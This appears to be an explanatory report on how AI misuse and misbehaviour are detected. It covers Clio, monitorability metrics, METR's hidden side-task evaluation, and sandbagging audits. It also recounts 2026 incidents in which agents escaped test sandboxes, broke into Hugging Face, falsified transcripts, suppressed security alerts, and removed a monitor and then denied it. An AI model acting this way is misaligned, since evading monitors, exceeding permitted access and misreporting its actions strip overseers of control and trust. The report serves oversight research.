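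Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions, both from real use and from deliberate tests, and rated 96% as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. These error rates hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because even if 2% of the summaries omit the click, hundreds of others include it. But a single dangerous request has only one summary, which may be among the 2%. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage summaries harder to validate. They compared these summaries with reviewers' judgements, but the reviewers read the summary first, so they had little reason to look for a problem it omitted.

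The method can also find some harms that nobody specified. The prompt includes a list of harmful behaviours and an instruction to flag other obviously harmful use. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found in real use was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

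### Clio and patterns across accounts

Some patterns appear only when a company compares many users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find them.

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sample, for example by stating what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
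3. A program groups the embeddings into clusters.
4. A model reads some conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a description, and related clusters go together under broader headings.
5. An analyst looks through the clusters on a map or in a list and picks out any that deserve a closer look.

The third step uses k-means, an old and simple method. The program picks k points as centres, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats. Each round reduces the total

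Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

until it settles. Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and mᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The program needs no description of abuse, only a notion of which conversations resemble one another. This is why Clio can bring up things that nobody thought to look for, and it's also why someone has to judge which of the clusters are bad.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in many languages, for which they knew the correct topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so the illustrative company could process its 10 million sessions for about $4,900. The accuracy test shows that Clio describes common topics accurately, but it doesn't measure how much abuse Clio finds, since the test conversations didn't contain hidden abuse.

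The evidence on abuse comes from individual cases. In one, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. In a third case, traffic from several accounts led Anthropic to people reselling access to Claude without permission. In some of these attempts, the wording varied too much for a simple search for repeated text to catch them, but the meanings were still similar.

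| Harm | What a single session shows | What reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Click farm | A click that could be part of a website test | Many sessions of one user |
| Coordinated spam | A permitted request for keywords | Requests on the same topic from many accounts |
| Resold access | Ordinary requests from different people | The combined traffic of a few accounts |
| Task divided between agents | One innocent-looking part of the task | All the agents' trajectories together |

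Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects surprises. After launching computer use, it examined a large sample of conversations, and before the 2024 US elections it examined conversations about politics. Most of the election clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. A few led Anthropic to investigate further and remove accounts, mainly for writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Staff always review the conversations before acting against an account.

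Another use is to check the classifiers that screen individual conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating for each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two correlated at 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed their monsters' fighting strength. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

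To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how someone might still extract private information from Clio's output. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size limits and the removal step so that a small group of authorised staff can trace a cluster to particular accounts. The size limits would otherwise hide a single abusive account. Clio does not analyse data from some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to keep their data.

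Even with the size limits switched off, Clio isn't good at finding rare cases. K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so one request for help with a weapon may end up among hundreds of harmless chemistry questions. If a cluster holds 500 conversations and the model reads 25 of them to write the description, it has a 5% chance of reading the dangerous one, and even then the description will probably be about the other 24. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

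## How detectors are tested, and whether models are becoming harder to monitor

Researchers need examples of serious cases to measure how often a detector misses them. Real cases are rare, and nobody has labelled the ones that went unnoticed, so researchers stage their own.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) write in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that, before releasing a model, a developer would like to know the probability that the monitor will fail to flag the session with the model's first dangerous action. No examples of that action exist yet, so researchers have to test the monitor on substitutes. A model following its normal instructions might almost never produce such a session. The test environment may differ from the one where the model will be used, and the real misbehaviour may not resemble any task the researchers thought of.

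| How researchers stage a case | Why they trust the label | What the test leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct a model to carry out a hidden task | They gave the instruction | Whether uninstructed misbehaviour looks the same |
| Train a flaw into a model | They put the flaw there | Whether a flaw that arises by itself leaves the same traces |
| Put a model in a tempting or impossible situation | Only misbehaviour could lead to the outcome | Whether the model would do the same outside a test |
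| Write or edit the record of a session | They inserted the harmful action | Whether any model would produce such a record |
| Recreate a past incident | People investigated the original | Whether a new model will fail in a new way |

Testing a monitor on agents that were instructed to misbehave can make it look better than it is. Researchers remove the instruction before the monitor reads the session, but Griffin and colleagues found that the agent's reasoning may still mention a "side task" that appears nowhere in the visible prompt. The monitor can then flag the session because of a clue that real misbehaviour wouldn't contain.

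Tempting situations avoid that problem because nobody tells the model to misbehave, but the model may recognise the test. In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. Depending on the model, the rate was 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding tool Codex. These figures count only written suspicions and don't show that any model behaved differently as a result. Still, it is risky to predict behaviour in ordinary sessions from a test if models suspect an evaluation in most attempts at it. UK AISI gave the same reason for caution about its own simulations of GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

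### Three types of test

OpenAI announced its own set of tests on 18 December 2025. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent. An agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't know French. Under this definition, the chain of thought must contain enough to predict the property in question, but it doesn't have to reflect everything that happens inside the model.

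An intervention test changes something in the agent's prompt and checks whether a monitor can detect the effect on the agent's behaviour. In one example, OpenAI gave a model a cybersecurity question and added that the model would not be deployed if it was found to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. In one run, the model reasoned that it should choose option C because C was wrong. In another, it simply gave a wrong answer, and it is unclear whether the error was deliberate.

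For this reason, intervention tests compare groups of answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong without the threat and 60 of 100 are wrong with it. If the threat never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it caused about 40 of the 60 errors, but the researchers can't tell which 40. They tell the monitor that the agent received the threat, even when it didn't. The monitor's instructions are then the same for both groups, and only the agent's text can lead it to a different verdict.

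In a related experiment in April 2025, summarised by Exame, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned a hint when it changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. OpenAI's definition avoids part of this dispute because it counts any evidence that lets the monitor make the right prediction.

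A process test measures whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning, and it involves no misbehaviour. It uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If every correct solution to a maths problem needs one of a few theorems, a model that answers correctly must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text. In OpenAI's example, one chain of thought named the Chinese remainder theorem, while another seemed to use it but was too confusing for a reader to be sure.

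An outcome-property test uses a situation where the result reveals what the agent did. If a coding task is impossible but all the software tests pass, the agent must have tampered with something. Researchers show the monitor the chain of thought, the actions and final answer, or the whole session, and it looks for evidence of the tampering. This is the closest of the three tests to catching real misbehaviour, but it only works where researchers can independently establish what happened, so it leaves out subtle harm that even they would struggle to label.

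### A score that ignores the base rate

OpenAI needed a score that could compare models which misbehave at different rates. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model misbehaves in half the test cases, a monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.99. If a better-behaved model misbehaves in only 1% of cases, the same monitor has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.66. The second model would look much harder to monitor even though the monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in both. F1 also ignores harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, so a monitor that flags everything can get a high F1 if most of the test cases are bad.

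Guan and colleagues therefore use

g-mean² = TPR × TNR = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The monitor in the example scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 at any base rate. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25. OpenAI's monitors rarely flag harmless cases in these tests, so in practice the score is close to recall. Intervention tests need a modified version, because the researchers don't know which individual answers the intervention changed.

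This score works well for comparing how readable two models are, but poorly for choosing which monitor a company should buy or build. For example, suppose monitor A has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, while monitor B has 90% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate. A scores higher, at 0.94 to B's 0.90. But in the illustrative company, where one session in 100,000 is bad, about one in 1,100 of A's alerts would be real, compared with one in 12 of B's. Most reviewers would accept missing five more of every 100 bad sessions to get so many fewer false alerts.

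*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instead sets a budget for false positives first and compares monitors within it. The paper also warns about monitors that give only a few different scores. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless sessions, no threshold can bring its false positive rate below 1% without switching the monitor off. Such a monitor could do well on g-mean² and still be unusable for a company whose budget is 0.1%.

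### OpenAI's findings in 2025

Guan and colleagues mostly used GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, as the monitor. They concluded that most of the leading models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final answers, and monitors given everything did best.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor because it gives the monitor more evidence, so a developer can improve monitorability by letting the model reason for longer before it acts. Monitorability was generally low when the reasoning was short or the monitor saw only actions. Guan and colleagues doubted that developers could rely on future systems in those conditions unless monitors became much better.

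Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of training OpenAI was using. The concern was that it might teach a model to replace ordinary language with a private shorthand. OpenAI also deliberately trained models under direct pressure on the text of their reasoning, and the tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. This check was useful because tests that had never detected a decline would have been weak evidence that none was happening.

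A developer can often reach a given level of ability with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. In the experiments, the smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computing power, together with any small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". The experiments can't show whether companies would find it commercially acceptable.

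A weak monitor improved when it had more time to think about a strong agent's session, and the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about them also helped in many of the tests, though Guan and colleagues regard this result as preliminary.

In one comparison, with each model set to its maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's models tended to have more monitorable reasoning than other companies' models. But the monitor, GPT-5, was also an OpenAI model, and by OpenAI's definition monitorability depends on the monitor. GPT-5 may be better at interpreting the reasoning of related models. Repeating the comparison with monitors from several companies would help show whether this explains the result.

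### METR's hidden side tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, ran a prototype evaluation of instructed misbehaviour in January 2026. It gave each agent an ordinary main task and a secret side task, then showed a monitor the session without the side task's instructions. The six main tasks ranged from looking up an election result on Wikipedia to a machine-learning exercise that takes a person hours. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a known security flaw and solving a puzzle that takes about two hours.

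Each monitor gave every session a probability that the agent had done something that should be flagged. METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent sessions raised an alert, which makes results easier to compare across monitors. When GPT-5 completed the side task, the monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. Access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning made less difference. METR had only summaries of that reasoning, but the monitors also caught the model very often without any reasoning, which left less room to improve.

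More capable models were better both as monitors and as agents evading them. METR ranks capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent finished the side task unnoticed. A company that keeps an old monitor while its agents improve should therefore expect more side tasks to go unnoticed, even if the old monitor doesn't share the new agents' flaws.

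In many of the failures, the monitor described the odd behaviour correctly but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. Others were arguably unfair to count against the monitor, because some side tasks left so little trace that METR doubted even a very capable monitor could be expected to notice them. METR warns that the set of tasks was small and that it had not tried hard to get the best performance from either agents or monitors. Most of the side tasks were also harmless in themselves, so a monitor that didn't flag an agent counting fruit may have noticed the behaviour and judged it acceptable.

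### An auditing game for sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example on a test of dangerous abilities. It is particularly hard to detect because, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity example, a model that holds back can give the same wrong answer as one that lacks the ability.

AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging and published the results on 9 December 2025. In an auditing game, one team prepares a set of models, some of them with a hidden flaw, and another team tries to identify the flawed ones. The second team has to commit to its conclusions before seeing any labels, as a developer would, whereas EleutherAI could use the labels to pick its best detectors.

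A useless method can pass a blind test by luck, especially if the test includes few models and many methods. If a test has five models, each with a 50% chance of sandbagging, a method that guesses at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If ten such methods guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 27%. A method that succeeds in a small test therefore needs another trial on new models before anyone relies on it. People also put the flaws in these models deliberately, so a method that finds them may be responding to how they were put in, as Anthropic suspected of its probes for sleeper agents.

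### The decline in 2026

OpenAI's assessment stayed favourable for a while. In a study of whether models can control their chain of thought, it still described their reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", although it named such control as one way this might end. In its May report, UK AISI expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. Taylor, the report's lead author, gave a personal view of oversight at the time as "pretty decent" and "Not great, not terrible".

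In September, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on the blog thezvi. The post adds that monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

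UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The agreement matters because AISI does not sell the models. But both organisations tested OpenAI's models, and there is less evidence of a decline at other companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also draws on others' reports.

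OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes results from an AISI simulation. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored sessions in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

### Why the results differ

The 19% and 51% seem to contradict METR's result, in which reasoning helped the monitors a great deal.

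| | METR, January 2026 | AISI, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Monitor | Average of several models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Missed without the agent's reasoning | 48% | 19% |
| Missed with the agent's reasoning | 20% | 51% |

As Exame points out, OpenAI does not give the number of sessions behind the AISI figures or explain why the monitor did worse. If the monitor judged the same sessions once with the reasoning and once without, there must have been at least 37, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. With 37 sessions, the monitor would have missed 7 and then 19. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the sessions were independent, so the result deserves attention even though it comes from one pair of models in one simulation.

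The reason for the extra misses is less clear. The agent's written justification may have led the monitor to accept actions it would otherwise have questioned. The monitor may also have become less likely to flag any session, including harmless ones. For example, raising a monitor's threshold could reduce its recall from 81% to 49% and its false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. The monitor would still distinguish good sessions from bad ones as well as before, and lowering the threshold would restore its recall. METR fixed the false positive rate at 5%, which rules out this explanation for its own result, but miss rates alone can't rule it out for AISI's. AISI says that models of the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

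The agents had also become better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more than 13,000 tasks that included instructions about how to write its reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The models in the 2025 findings were probably closer to the two older models in this respect, so their reasoning was largely a by-product of solving the task. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it for a reader, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence even if the model never does so unprompted.

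Some of the difference comes from what researchers tested. The 2025 tests mainly measured how readable a model's reasoning is when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these conditions and, separately, adversarial ones. Astra's monitorability fell further when researchers told it to evade the monitor. Those results show what the model can do under instruction, but they don't show how often it would try without being told. OpenAI's standard tests showed a decline too. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most of the output lengths tested, so its tendency to write less can't explain the whole drop.

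The 2025 finding on reinforcement learning may still be correct for the models it covered. Guan and colleagues limited it to the scale of training at the time and listed reasons to expect monitorability to fall later, such as penalties for long reasoning and accidental pressure on the reasoning text during training. Nobody has publicly shown which of these, if any, caused the decline in Astra.

Finally, the choice of test cases can change the result. When Griffin and colleagues kept the monitor and the tasks the same and varied only how they produced the staged cases, the measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23.0%. That range is wider than many of the differences between models that companies report. Miss rates from different companies' tests therefore can't be compared unless the companies staged their cases in the same way. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessors is stronger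 evidence of a decline than any contrast between separate studies, because OpenAI gave the models the same tests.

### What researchers can still measure

A developer can still measure a monitor's false positive rate on real traffic, but recall becomes harder to measure as models improve. A model that rarely misbehaves provides few cases to test the monitor on. Guan and colleagues already had to exclude some tests from comparisons because a model hadn't shown enough of the behaviour being tested.

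The same problem arises when the number of flags falls. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The number of correct flags depends on the monitor's recall as well as the model's behaviour, so 80 correct flags could mean 100 bad sessions with 80% recall or 200 with 40% recall. Astra may well behave better, and OpenAI has other evidence that it does, but a lower flag count is not enough to establish this for a model that is also harder to monitor.

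Process tests avoid the shortage of misbehaviour cases because they can use any maths problem with a known route to the answer. A developer can run them on every new model and check whether scores fall. Guan and colleagues hope that scores on such neutral tests also indicate how well a monitor would catch misbehaviour, and they found some support for this in models from 2025. This relationship could fail to hold for a model with good control of its reasoning, which might explain its mathematics clearly but leave out why it deleted a file. Researchers would have to keep checking the neutral tests against cases of actual misbehaviour, which are becoming scarce.

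Common tests would at least make the trend comparable between companies. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief recommended research on monitorability and work on standards for it. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets, the code for g-mean², and a filter that makes intervention tests less sensitive to questions where random variation hides the effect. The Forum's brief also accepted that rewarding a model for good individual reasoning steps might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. To decide whether it does, a developer needs to know the size of that loss. Measuring the loss is a more modest use of the score than certifying that a monitor is safe to rely on.

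Failures are more informative than successes in these tests. A monitor that misses 20% of a set of staged cases has a weakness its developer can study, but a developer whose monitor misses almost none has learned only about that set. Griffin and colleagues measured low miss rates for several weeks before the rates rose, and a team with a shorter deadline would have reported a strong monitor. They argue that anyone who treats a low miss rate as evidence about real use must explain explicitly why the staged cases are informative, and they consider this an unsolved problem.

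Even a convincing argument would address only part of the risk. A framework from METR, which Griffin and colleagues describe, also covers which agents have a monitor at all, whether an agent could disable it, and whether people would recognise a real case after the monitor flagged it. A company can check which agents have a monitor from its own records more easily than it can estimate a miss rate.

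Past incidents give researchers real test cases. AISI found them valuable for designing its simulations of GPT-6 Astra and believes it can scale the method up considerably. But a test built from an earlier failure is designed to detect that same failure, and AISI says spotting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question", as Help Net Security reports.

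## How the incidents of 2026 were discovered

In 2026 several organisations had to find real sessions in which a model misbehaved, many of them in tests of cyberattack skills. Their accounts give some evidence of how detection works when researchers have not staged the session and so do not know where to look.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
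| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | At most 5 days |
| The same break-in, seen from OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | OpenAI, from unusual account activity on its own systems | 8–9 days |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI | 6–11 weeks |
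| Anthropic models reach outside systems during tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of past test runs | Up to 4 months |
| Incident in a Google test | May | By September | Google, which confirmed it in September | Up to 5 months |
| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team, from unusual data transfers | Up to 3 days |
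| OpenAI coding agent suppresses security alerts | 3 October | 3 October | OpenAI | Same day |
| OpenAI coding agent removes a monitor | 6 October | 6 October | OpenAI | Same day |

Some of these delays are upper limits, because the companies may have noticed the incidents before Anthropic published its review on 30 July and Google confirmed its case in September. Anthropic's delay is also long partly because it reviewed old runs and found old cases. A company that never did so would report shorter delays but know of fewer incidents. The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

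Sometimes outsiders found the evidence. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so counting edits would have been enough to detect the anomaly.

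### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents made contact on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

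OpenAI lists several earlier warnings in its technical report on the incident.

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board of this kind, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
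- On 5 July another alert followed an outage that the agents' activity had caused. Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server, took it offline and blocked the route they had used.

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI noticed the June alert but failed to act on it, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as both missed and not acted on. The tool raised the alarm within about a day of the agents first taking administrator control of the server, and responders correctly worked out which test was responsible, but the run was mistakenly allowed to continue. A better detector would have told responders little they didn't already know.

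In July the responders acted, but they treated the event as a security problem and closed the hole. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The team that had seen such activity in May could have told them, and they might then have asked why agents kept looking for a way out and whether the next group would do the same.

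Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in. The model that did most of the damage had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, so it might have tried the same things in a later test. Even so, OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI is the only source for the history of the alerts, because its investigation process was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work.

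OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and an outside account that the agents had used appeared in both investigations. The two companies compared their findings and established that they were investigating the same incident.

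The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, while people were investigating, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Gaps in coverage and errors by the detector

A monitor can miss an incident because nobody ran it on the relevant sessions, or because it ran on them but raised no alert. The first is a gap in coverage, which a company can find by checking its records. The second is a detection error, which is much harder to find. A case in which the monitor raised an alert but people let the agents continue is neither a coverage gap nor a detection error.

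| Case | Was a monitor covering the work? | Was there an alert? | What did people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI test, 27 June | Security tools | Yes | Investigated and let the run continue |
| OpenAI test, 5 July | Security tools | Yes, after an outage | Closed the route and resumed tests two days later |
| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Security tools, but no monitor reading the chain of thought | OpenAI lists none until 19 July | Stopped the tests on 19 July |
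| AISI test, 25–28 July | General security monitoring, but nothing built for the test | Yes, on 28 July | Ended all runs within an hour |
| OpenAI coding task, 3 October | Yes | The monitor recorded its findings, but the alerts didn't go out | Noticed the same day; no automatic stop |
| OpenAI coding task, 6 October | The agent left the monitor out of the new code | Not severe enough for an automatic stop | Noticed the same day |

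The clearest gap in monitoring was OpenAI's in July. OpenAI already had monitors that read the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. Anthropic's monitoring, as described earlier, had a similar gap.

A company that measures coverage as a share of its traffic can easily overlook such a gap, because misbehaviour isn't spread evenly. The share of bad sessions that the company catches is

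share of bad sessions that a monitor reads × monitor's recall

If a monitor with 90% recall reads 99% of all sessions, but half of the bad sessions are in the remaining 1%, the company catches only 45% of the bad sessions (0.5 × 0.9). OpenAI's March coverage figure of 99.9% was for its coding agents only and did not include the test runs that later caused trouble.

OpenAI reports that the chain-of-thought monitors it deployed afterwards would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to help its monitors catch more of this kind of behaviour in retrospective reviews. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, the result has the same weakness as OpenAI's earlier replays of known incidents. The claim also assumes that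 the person paged would have stopped the run, which the on-call staff decided not to do in June.

There may also have been a detector error. OpenAI's timeline lists alerts on 5 July and 19 July but none in between, although agents were using the internet and attacking another company for several of those days. Either the security tools recorded this activity and didn't flag it, or they had no sensors in the right places. OpenAI's later plan to give all its research environments the same basic monitoring suggests that coverage was uneven, but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

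The records may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but a company that relies on transcripts needs to know which copies agents can alter.

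Reading the transcripts was hard even when investigators knew roughly what to look for. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that the investigation cost about $400,000 in credits for running models. They warn that their data left out a small part of the communication and activity of the agents under investigation.

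AISI had a different gap. According to its *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given agents internet access to measure their full abilities, and monitored them only with its general security systems. On the morning of 28 July, those systems flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's transcript, and soon found that the agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The report confirms the secondhand account of the test discussed earlier and adds that the project's human maintainer refused the code.

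Unusual traffic triggered the alert, which might not have come if the agent had done the same things over an ordinary connection. A monitor built for the test would also have needed a rule about which actions were forbidden. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the institute's technical report.

All the alerts in June and July came from ordinary security tools that watch networks, servers and accounts, rather than from chain-of-thought monitors, which read an agent's reasoning. This is a good reason to connect the security tools to the teams that study model behaviour. But the alerts don't provide a fair comparison of the two approaches, because no chain-of-thought monitor was running on OpenAI's July tests and AISI had no monitor built for its own tests.

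### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The October cases happened during routine coding, not tests of cyberattack skills. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one agent treated an instruction not to send messages as permission to suppress security alerts, and that another removed a monitor while copying code and later denied doing so. OpenAI described both cases on 20 October in an update to an incident report. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected.

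The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that OpenAI noticed each case on the day it happened. That was much faster than in July, but neither case reached the top severity level, the only one that triggers an automatic stop. On 3 October the monitor kept running and saving the reasons for its flags, so its recall may not have dropped. The failure was in delivering the alert. On 6 October the agent created a coverage gap, since any work done with the new code would have been unmonitored.

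Removing a monitor is arguably more severe than its immediate effects suggest, because it makes every later problem in that program less likely to be noticed, whereas somebody will probably notice the damage from a deleted file. OpenAI also found several cases in which agents had launched software without monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

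OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. They may have been overzealous in following instructions, or they may tend to avoid monitoring and look for a justification. OpenAI is building tests to find out which. A company would want to stop the action in either case, but agents that tend to avoid monitoring would be more likely to find another way to do it after OpenAI had blocked this one.

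### Tens of thousands of cases

In September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which leading models had taken actions that independent evaluators would consider problematic. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of the report, the incidents came from both internal tests and real use, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Many had not become public.

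This suggests that the published incidents are a small part of what companies have found, but it doesn't show how often models misbehave, because calculating a rate also requires the number of runs. If there were 30,000 incidents, they would be 10% of 300,000 runs but 0.1% of 30 million. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of adversarial test runs, where it had no other way to complete the task. A million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents, none of them in ordinary use.

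The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from the major developers. The number Axios reported is hundreds of times higher. Both figures could be correct if METR groups related actions and the companies count each flagged run separately.

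The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them, and a company that doesn't look will have few to report. After July, OpenAI used monitors to review millions of recorded runs. A sudden rise in known incidents could therefore mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are running more agents, or that companies have started looking.

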